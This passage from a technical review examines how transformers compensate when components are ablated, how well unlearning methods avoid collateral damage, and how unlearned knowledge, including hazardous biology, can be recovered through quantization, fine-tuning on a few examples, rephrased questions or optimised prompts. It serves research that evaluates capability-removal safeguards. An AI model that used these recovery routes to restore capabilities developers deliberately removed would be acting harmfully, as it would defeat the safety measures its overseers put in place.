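They also tested eight larger models that have no documented backups. From each, they removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten highest-ranked heads. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the induction heads with ten random heads. But the gradient method that had scored 0.665 on GPT-2 small did slightly better on average (6.9 times as much damage against 6.7), and it ranks heads without removing the induction heads first. So far, ranking heads after a removal has clearly beaten ranking them in the intact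 model only on GPT-2 small.

### Other ways to search again

A greedy search, like the one Bair and colleagues used, can also find components that matter only after others have been ablated. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a version that stops after ten heads or when a step gains less than 5 per cent of what the first step gained. This version considers only the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated alone in the intact model, so it would miss a fully dormant backup.

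A simpler option is to rerun the original search on the ablated model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. In four models, the second search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact backup, but according to the paper, a backup could be spread over many connections or appear only with different data or a different search objective. The search also relied on gradients, and a gradient method applied only after the ablation scored 0.767 on GPT-2 small.

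Standard methods corrupt one part of a working network at a time and measure the effect, so they miss cases where either of two paths is enough to produce the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the opposite search, which starts from a corrupted network and restores one path at a time. This reveals both paths, since each can bring the behaviour back without the other. Circuits found by combining the two searches were more complete and varied less between runs.

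Restoration may work less well for backups that increase their output only after an ablation. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads together contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Restoring their intact output would supply only about a third of what they contribute after the ablation.

### Controls that disturb the network equally

Ablating a component removes what it computed, but it also disturbs the network, and any disturbance of the same size might do similar damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) separated the two effects in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence.

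Mean-ablating a block changes its output by a list of numbers, one for each channel at each position in the image. For the control, Kousar and Zia made the same change with the channels shuffled. If the real change were (3, 0, −4), the control could be (−4, 3, 0). Both have size 5 and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled change no longer matches what the block computed. Ablating an equal number of random heads is a weaker control because those heads may be in less sensitive places or have smaller outputs.

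In the smallest model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points over 50,000 images. The shuffled controls lowered it by almost the same amount, 0.016 points more on average. The most harmful ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and its control lowered it by 1.29. In an ordinary ablation study, this block would count as the most important in the network, but the result mainly shows that the network is sensitive to disturbances at that point.

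The method can detect a block's contribution when there is one. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers that use only attention, some ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage, respectively, than their controls. The contrast with MambaVision arises partly because ablating MambaVision's blocks does so little damage overall. Relative to the overall damage, the part specific to a block's computation was about as large in the smallest MambaVision (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), but much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91).

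One shuffle is not always enough. With a single shuffle, ablating the first block of Swin-T seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than its control, but with ten shuffles the difference was only 0.32 points.

Removing many blocks together gave a very different result. The control in this table shuffles all the blocks in a stage of the network in the same way, which preserves how far their changes point in the same direction. This affects their combined size, since two equal changes in the same direction add up to twice the size of one, while two unrelated changes add up to only about 1.4 times.

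| Removed from the smallest model | Points lost | Multiple of separate losses | Points lost, control | Multiple of separate losses, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| All 6 attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 | 2.5 |

The attention blocks clearly do something together that single ablations hide. But the controls also did 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage together as separately across the three model sizes. For most of the strongest pairs of blocks, the controls reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this kind of non-additive damage "the signature of redundancy", but that description is too strong if equally large disturbances can also produce it.

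The multiple of 1.9 for GPT-2 small falls within the range of Kousar and Zia's controls, so it would be weak evidence of backups by itself. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one measures logits and the other measures accuracy, which can fall suddenly once a network has used up its margin. The wrong sets and the freezing test are better evidence.

Matched controls can be hard to construct when the target is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* studied a group of heads that made up more than half of some layers. Any control with the same number of heads in each layer therefore had to include some of the heads under study, so the paper added a second control that matched only the total number.

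### Reading a behaviour that survives

If an unwanted behaviour survives an ablation, the removed parts may have been irrelevant, a backup may have taken over, the ablation may have weakened components that opposed the behaviour, or the measurement may have been poor. These are the main explanations, and the next table gives a test to distinguish each pair.

| Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
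|---|---|
| Irrelevant parts or a backup | Ablate the removed parts together with each candidate. A backup's effect grows once they are gone. If they were irrelevant, no candidate's effect should grow. |
| Irrelevant parts or released opposition | Hold the suppressing components at their intact output after the removal. The behaviour weakens only if opposition had been released. |
| A backup or released opposition | Ablate the component that changed, before and after the removal. Ablating a backup weakens the behaviour more afterwards. Ablating a suppressing component strengthens it, but less than before. |
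| Irrelevant parts or a poor measurement | Try other replacement values, new prompts and a margin instead of accuracy. Irrelevant parts continue to have no effect. |
| A backup or a poor measurement | Hold the candidates at their intact output and compare them with components that barely responded. Only backups should make a clear difference. |
| Released opposition or a poor measurement | Weaken the removed signal in steps. Real suppression should shrink steadily along with it. |

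More than one explanation can be true at once, as in the GPT-2 small circuit. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated the circuit's groups of heads in many combinations. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.30 logits, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 2.27. Removing the suppressing heads raised the margin much less when the name movers had already been removed, because there was less left to suppress.

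Joint damage can therefore exceed the sum of the separate effects even when there is no backup. Per pair of heads, the interaction between name movers and suppressing heads was 5 to 7 times as large as that between name movers and backups. Conditional co-ablation should distinguish suppressing heads from backups, since a suppressing head's effect shrinks after the name movers are removed, which makes its score negative.

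Gupta and colleagues tried another way to distinguish suppressing heads from backup heads. They removed the name-retrieving heads' output only from the input of particular later heads. The suppressing heads still reduced their suppression, but the backup heads hardly responded. Apparently, suppressing heads react directly to the signal they suppress, while backup heads react to wider changes in the network.

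Different tests can give different results for the same head. Gong and colleagues use L10H6 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in L10H6 (a change of −0.012, within two standard errors of zero). They changed the signal in only two of the three name movers, but the third is in the same layer as L10H6 and cannot influence it.

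A more likely reason is that zero ablation removes everything the name movers write, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only the part that depends on which name is right. They also measured the head's total effect rather than its direct effect. L10H6 may respond to the absence of any copied name, though neither study tested this.

Even a standard method can give poor measurements that are hard to notice. Mean ablation of the name mover L9H6 leaves no signal on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found that for 40 per cent of prompt pairs it left a signal stronger than the intact one, in the same or the opposite direction. The same was true of 8 per cent of pairs for L9H9, another name mover. The choice of metric also matters. In MambaVision, real ablations and their controls had different effects on the probability of the right class but almost the same effect on its rank, so the difference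 was in the model's confidence.

### What another round of removal costs

A developer who finds backups can ablate them and search again, but each round removes more of the network. Gong and colleagues measured part of the resulting damage by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's predictions on unrelated text before and after ablation. Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups gave a divergence of 0.09. Replacing those backups with the eight top-ranked heads gave 0.14. Replacing them with the heads ranked ninth to sixteenth gave 0.86, much more than the 0.24 from eight random heads.

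Mistakes also carry over from one round to the next. If the first round adds four unrelated heads to the known set, the next search is less accurate, as the drop from 0.94 to 0.74 showed. That search will probably select more unrelated heads, and removing them causes collateral damage with no benefit.

Collateral damage may be greater in larger models, where more heads contribute to the backup response. One head produced 90 per cent of the positive backup response in Pythia-1B, while the same share came from 34 heads in Pythia-12B. Removing 34 heads to eliminate one simple behaviour is much more likely to damage something useful than removing one.

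Predicting unrelated text is a lenient test of whether a model has kept its abilities, because most words in ordinary text are easy to predict. A developer would need to repeat harder tests, such as written mathematics, after every round of removal. They would also need to stop when removing more components weakens the unwanted property no more than a matched control does.

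## What unlearning costs the knowledge that should stay

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights through further training instead of switching components off, but like targeted ablation, it tends to remove useful knowledge along with the unwanted kind. One likely cause is entanglement, where both kinds share internal structure.

### The trade-off curve

An unlearning task has two sets of data. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its performance should stay the same. Many methods train on both at once, making the model worse on the forget set while preserving its performance on the retain set. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model should also fail on rephrased versions of the forget set's questions, and that unlearning should require fewer resources than training a new model without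 the unwanted data.

Researchers often measure a model's performance on text by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. If the loss on biology articles rises by 0.4, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about a third (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

Every unlearning method has gentler and more aggressive settings. Suppose one setting raises the loss on the forget set by 0.2 and on the retain set by 0.01, while a more aggressive one raises them by 0.8 and 0.3. Plotting these pairs for many settings gives the method's trade-off curve. If a second method raises the retain loss by only 0.005, it may be more precise, or it may have removed less of the target knowledge.

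A fair comparison therefore holds the amount of forgetting equal for both methods. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the areas under the two curves. It also records how much the model had forgotten under each method by the time its general score fell to 95 per cent of its starting value.

### Training knowledge into removable components

Most unlearning methods start from a trained model, in which the unwanted knowledge could be anywhere. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves some components for that knowledge before training begins so that developers can later set them to zero.

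They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology, about 3.7 per cent of the text, as the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treated articles in three ways:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole network made predictions, but only the reserved components learned from them.
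- On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved components were set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, the whole network trained as usual.

Setting the reserved components to zero after training is a zero ablation, but it avoids the common problem of exposing the other components to values that didn't occur in training. They have already trained with zeros in those places.

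Shilov and colleagues compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they estimated a compute penalty for each one. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less computation.

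| Compute penalty (%) | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The loss of general knowledge was small, but the loss in related subjects was much larger. Some of that larger loss is probably unavoidable, because learning biology helps a model predict text about medicine, and even the weak filter had a penalty of 7 per cent there. The filters' negative penalties arise because the filtered models used the computation saved on biology to train on other articles. Masking's penalty on general knowledge is therefore more than 5 per cent when measured against filtering.

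In exchange, masking handles mislabelled data better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish ability. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

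Once the reserved components handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text probably changes mostly those components too. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Masking still weakened the model's English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's English was about as good as a filtered model's 80 per cent of the way through training.

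The masked biology model also resisted relearning. Shilov and colleagues trained it on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 325 for the weakly filtered one. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 50. Because general damage might also slow relearning, they repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a general loss similar to the masked model's. The masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one. However, its biology loss improved faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been removed only superficially.

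These results are less informative about removing knowledge that a model already has. Even before ablation, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model would be with 15 per cent of the computation, so much of the apparent removal was a failure to learn biology. A looser version reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30 per cent before ablation and 88 per cent after, which is better evidence that a network can learn a subject and then lose most of it through ablation.

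*Modular pretraining enables access control* (2026) reports similar results at a larger scale. Its method, GRAM, confines knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code to separate removable modules. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, general performance stayed close to that of models trained on filtered data.

### Entanglement as a cause of damage

Selective Gradient Masking also lets researchers vary entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia data. One used ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps. They did not zero the reserved components afterwards, because they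 wanted to see how other unlearning methods would affect models with different degrees of entanglement.

They first checked that the separation had worked. For each of 1,024 sampled articles, they averaged the model's final-layer activity over all tokens to get one point per article. They then measured in three ways how far the biology points were from those for other subjects. Separation increased with masking on all three measures, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent masking. As a control, they compared related subjects, such as medicine, with unrelated ones. These also moved apart, perhaps because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology, but three to four times less.

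Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values.
- RMU pushes the model's internal activity on biology text in random directions and keeps its activity on other text close to the original.

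Each method was run with four to six settings and five random seeds, and the models were compared at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Reduction in retained loss | Effect on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less damage | About 4 times less damage |
| RMU | About 4 times less damage | No clear pattern |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times less damage | Slightly less damage |

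The table compares the most separated models, with at least 60 per cent masking, to the model without masking. The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing, because grouping the models by damage gave the same two groups as grouping them by separation. For weight divergence, the error ranges overlapped. For RMU, the model with 20 per cent masking was an exception and did about as well as the most separated ones.

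RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as weight divergence did, so the choice of method mattered much more than separation. But a method can do little damage because its changes are shallow. Shilov and colleagues' test suggests this is true of RMU, since models relearned the removed knowledge quickly.

This experiment is stronger evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage than earlier work, which compared different forget sets or different algorithms on the same model. It is not conclusive because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, masking changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in particular components and, in Shilov and colleagues' model, left biology poorly learned. If the most separated models knew less biology at the start, a rise of 0.4 in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in every model.

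### Damage to nearby and distant text

If shared structure spreads the damage, knowledge close to the forget set should suffer most. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on those passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on the other nine topics.

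For all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on text about the same topic, and least on text about other topics. For one combination, Llama with gradient ascent, Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect other knowledge.

| Text tested | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of before | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
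|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Gradient ascent was very imprecise. Accuracy on unrelated topics fell by 2.9 points, nearly a third of the 9.3-point drop on the forget set. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose about half as much on unrelated text as on the forget set (ln 2.31 ÷ ln 4.97 ≈ 0.52). The two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65 per cent, so the gradient ascent results show how damage spreads but not how much is inevitable.

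Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, from features such as passage length and the similarity of the two sets of text. For a topic they had kept out of training, the best predictor for each model and method explained 58 to 89 per cent of the variation in damage. Those figures are slightly too high because the best of three predictors was chosen after seeing the test results. The most useful single feature was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the text being tested; greater distance predicted less damage. A developer could use this to choose which kept abilities to test first.

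### Why similar examples suffer together

A model never trained on the deleted data would also be worse than the original at related material, so comparing an unlearned model only with the original can exaggerate collateral damage. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) therefore compared unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained from scratch without the deleted images. They call the extra damage near the deleted images "localised collateral forgetting".

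They derived the effect for a simple linear model, whose prediction for an example with features x is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, where θ is the list of weights. To forget an example x_f, gradient ascent repeatedly moves θ along x_f, in whichever direction increases the error. Each step changes the prediction for a kept example x_q in proportion to ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, which measures how similar the two examples are. The extra squared error on x_q, compared with retraining, is therefore approximately

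c σ² ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps, but not on x_q. If all examples have length 1, a kept example with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one has 16 times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.2.

Training on the retain set during unlearning does not fully prevent collateral damage. In a related model that assigns random labels to the deleted examples, Dolgova and Stich proved that training on all the retained data can restore correct predictions on that data while leaving errors on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. A test that reuses the retain set would miss these errors.

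They then deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network retrained without them still recognises many of the deleted couches because it has learned from the others, so good unlearning should match that network's accuracy on the deleted pictures, not reduce accuracy to zero.

| Accuracy (%) | Deleted couches | Kept couches | All kept images | New couches | All new images |
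|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 47.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 98.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted images. Across all kept images, its accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of retraining, but on kept couches it was 25 points below. Couches make up only about one in 200 of the kept images, so this loss has little effect on the average. After gradient ascent, accuracy was slightly lower on kept couches than on deleted ones. Random labelling did broader damage, lowering accuracy on new images overall but not on new couches.

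The local teacher is Dolgova and Stich's own method. They trained a small network, the teacher, on the kept images most similar to the deleted ones, then trained the main network to give the teacher's answers for the deleted images. Accuracy on the three groups of couches differed from retraining by 4.9 points on average, while every other method they tested differed by at least 12.4. Accuracy on new couches was still 6.6 points below retraining, and random labelling came closer there. Influence unlearning was slightly closer to retraining across all kept images and all new images. When they trained the teacher on random kept images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for retraining, so the similar images evidently provided information about what the network should still know.

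### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

If damage spreads through shared structure, confining the changes to the weights that store the unwanted knowledge might seem to be the solution. Lee and colleagues tested this by controlling where a model learned it. They used questions about invented authors, with 10 per cent as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. The experiment had three steps:

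1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
2. Choose a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons and train only their output weights on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing either those output weights or those of a different random 10 per cent.

Knowing the right location made no reliable difference. Lee and colleagues compared unlearning in the right neurons with unlearning in the wrong ones, using two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the trade-off. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the area under the trade-off curve was 0.619 for the right neurons and 0.625 for the wrong ones. The average differences were tiny, but each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small benefit is possible.

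In a separate test, choosing neurons at random gave a better trade-off in both models than any of three existing methods for locating knowledge. These methods may have failed to find the right neurons, but the controlled experiment suggests that finding them would not have helped much.

Boglioni and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their testbed, LACUNA, uses models with 1 and 7 billion parameters that have memorised the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and trained each group's details into its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set, so the two sets were stored in different weights.

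Localisation precision is the probability that an unlearning method changes a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups more than one from elsewhere. Some versions of the score also consider the direction of the change. A score of 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an oracle that could change only the right weights scored 0.915.

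| Method | Forget-set answers still matched (%) | Retain-set answers still matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The percentages are the share of tokens in the correct email address that the model still predicted. The oracle removed the most and damaged general performance less than SimNPO did. It also leaked fewer addresses after further training, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and driving-licence numbers.

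But the oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its success may not come from location alone. A fairer control would apply the same objective to the same number of wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did.

Where the models stored their knowledge may explain the rest of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues trained the whole model on the retain set, so the neurons that held the unwanted facts also held wanted ones. In LACUNA, the personal details in the retain set could not be stored in the weights for the forget set. Changing only the weights that held the unwanted knowledge could therefore protect those details in LACUNA but not the wanted facts in Lee and colleagues' models. If so, knowing where unwanted knowledge is stored helps mainly when those weights hold little else worth keeping, which agrees with Wybitul and colleagues' finding about entanglement.

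Location may also matter more for how thoroughly knowledge disappears than for what else is damaged. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the weights in which it had located particular concepts, and mostly just kept the model from using them. Ablating those weights removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) likewise found that the robustness of unlearning depended strongly on how researchers chose the components to train.

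### Closeness and difficulty

None of these experiments sorts the kept knowledge by difficulty. Shilov et al. and Wybitul et al. sort it by subject, while Su et al. and Dolgova and Stich sort it by similarity to the forget set. Boglioni et al. used both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, but only to check, before unlearning, that memorising the personal details had not harmed the models.

A question's closeness to the unlearned subject is separate from its difficulty. After a model unlearns biology, "Which organ pumps blood?" is a close but easy question, while a competition geometry problem is distant but hard. Closeness affects how much decision margin an answer loses, and difficulty affects how much it had to begin with. Suppose unlearning subtracts 0.5 from the margin on close questions and 0.1 from the margin on distant ones. The model would still answer the blood question correctly if its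 margin had been 3, but it would get a geometry problem with a margin of 0.05 wrong. A model could therefore pass a test of nearby facts and still fail at difficult work in an unrelated subject.

The two properties can also be confused in the results. In the couch experiment, the retrained network recognised only 49.6 per cent of new couches, compared with 72.1 per cent of new images overall. Couches were therefore harder than average as well as closest to the deleted images, so some of their extra loss may come from difficulty. Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in five other classes, but deleting half of a class's pictures probably makes any class harder, because fewer are left to learn from.

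To separate the two effects, researchers would need easy and hard questions both near the forget set and far from it, all in the same format. They would also need to record margins, not just accuracy. In Su and colleagues' experiment, perplexity on unrelated topics more than doubled while accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Many answers may therefore have stayed correct by a much smaller margin than before.

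## Whether removed knowledge comes back

After unlearning, a model can give wrong answers while the knowledge is still in its weights. If unlearning moves the right answer from first to second place among thousands of possible answers, the model scores zero on a test that checks only its most likely answer, although most of the information is still there. A very low score can even be a sign of remaining knowledge. On a four-option test, a model with no knowledge of the subject should get about 25 per cent right. A model that gets only 5 per cent right probably still identifies the right answers and selects others.

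Researchers therefore try to bring the knowledge back by asking the model a new question or training it further, neither of which self-repair requires. What the researcher supplied determines how much a recovery shows about the knowledge left in the model.

| The model answers correctly after | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A different question | The knowledge was in the weights, and unlearning blocked only some ways of reaching it | The new question gave the answer away or made it easy to guess |
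| Training on other facts | The knowledge was probably in the weights, and the training undid a general tendency to withhold it | The other facts taught the model a pattern that helps it guess |
| Training on the removed material | Very little, unless the model relearns unusually fast | The training taught the knowledge again |

### Questions that link several facts

A model that no longer identifies a person as a French citizen may still correctly name the continent that person's country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. It combines facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books in six logical forms, such as following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives and reasoning backwards from something that isn't true. Before unlearning, their three models correctly answered 82 to 85 per cent of direct questions about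 the Wikidata facts and 61 to 66 per cent of linked ones.

They tested six unlearning methods. Two of them, gradient ascent and RMU, appeared in the previous section. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

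The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy lost is a share of the original accuracy, and figures for linked questions are averaged over the six forms. The last two columns show the share of successfully unlearned questions that the model answered again when its weights were stored at lower precision.

| Method | Accuracy lost, direct (%) | Accuracy lost, linked (%) | Recovered, direct (%) | Recovered, linked (%) |
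|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 70.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.9 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 39.2 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | 15.0 | 55.9 | 49.3 |

On average, linked questions showed less forgetting than direct questions in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and method. The form of the question mattered more. After the task-vector method, Llama lost 63.5 per cent of its accuracy on chains of facts but only 27.6 per cent on questions that required reasoning backwards.

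Some of the backward questions may not test the removed knowledge. In one example, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person doesn't, and the model has to draw the conclusion. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore could work out that the person is not his student. After attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on backward questions rose by 44 per cent of its original value, so the score must depend on something besides the removed facts. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would show how many of these questions can be answered by logic alone, but the benchmark doesn't include such a model.

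Storing weights with less precision restored more than four fifths of the answers unlearned through gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, even though lowering precision adds no information. The usual explanation is that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid the change.

Qian and colleagues also tried altering the prompt and sampling five answers instead of taking the most likely one. Across all three tests, recovery was higher for linked questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Sampling overstates recovery when there are few possible answers, because a single correct answer among the five counts as a success. A model guessing at random among six continents would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

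The loss of general ability varied widely. On Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama kept 99.2 per cent of its original performance after RMU but only 49.9 per cent after PALU. RMU did almost no collateral damage, but much of the knowledge was recoverable. Recovery rates were low after PALU, but this may be because the model was too damaged to pass a recovery test rather than because the knowledge was gone. It is also unclear how much PALU removed, because Qian and colleagues report 93.0 per cent forgetting on Llama in their summary, which is higher than any of their figures for individual question types.

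### Training on other facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger found that much unlearned knowledge was recoverable. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of different events, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They then trained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had deleted every fact, this training should not have helped the model on the test.

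Recovery was measured as the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods tested. Even when RMU was set so aggressively that it caused severe collateral damage, with accuracy on retained knowledge falling to 25 per cent, training still recovered much of the removed knowledge.

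To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid some in a model. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, then ran unlearning on the second half only, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35 per cent after unlearning, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent. They noted that the test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, because training on some facts would not recover the others.

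Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same recovery training, so these two methods had left little to recover. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial than pretrained knowledge and therefore easier to remove. If so, experiments with invented people, which are common in unlearning research, may overstate how well the methods remove pretrained knowledge.

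They had no such comparison for knowledge from pretraining. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows why one is needed. Feng, Xu and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a language model released before a popular set of questions about invented authors existed, and trained it on some of those questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors in the set, whom it could not have known about. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess. In an unlearned model, the same increase would have looked like recovered knowledge.

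Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the answers to a biology test, and the same prompt raised an ordinary model's score on that test from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. But new information probably doesn't explain every recovery. In an earlier experiment they describe, RMU lowered a model's score on hazardous biology from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4, though so few examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology.

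The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made networks unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, then trained them further on only the retained images. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the unlearned pictures rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100. A network trained from scratch without those pictures also started at about 50 per cent, but the same further training barely changed its accuracy. The retained images alone therefore could not have caused the recovery, so the networks that unlearned the pictures must have kept some trace of them.

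This comparison works only with hard examples. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical aeroplanes, the network that had never seen them still recognised nearly all of them, so the comparison could not reveal hidden knowledge. A developer who tests for recovery with easy questions could miss surviving knowledge for the same reason.

Recovery was strongest in networks whose weights had moved least from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights further from those values, for example by adding random noise and then retraining on the retained images. These methods resisted recovery much better, but the most resistant ones also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Lower precision did not bring back the removed images in these networks, so the two kinds of recovery probably have different causes.

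The form of the questions used in retraining also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a language model unlearn invented authors, then retrained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions that asked for the names of different authors. They then tested whether it could give the unlearned authors' full names. Surprisingly, the second set brought back more of the names with all three unlearning methods, even though questions in the first set often contained the missing names. Unlearning had apparently suppressed answers to one form of question, and training on that form undid the suppression. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made recovery less likely.

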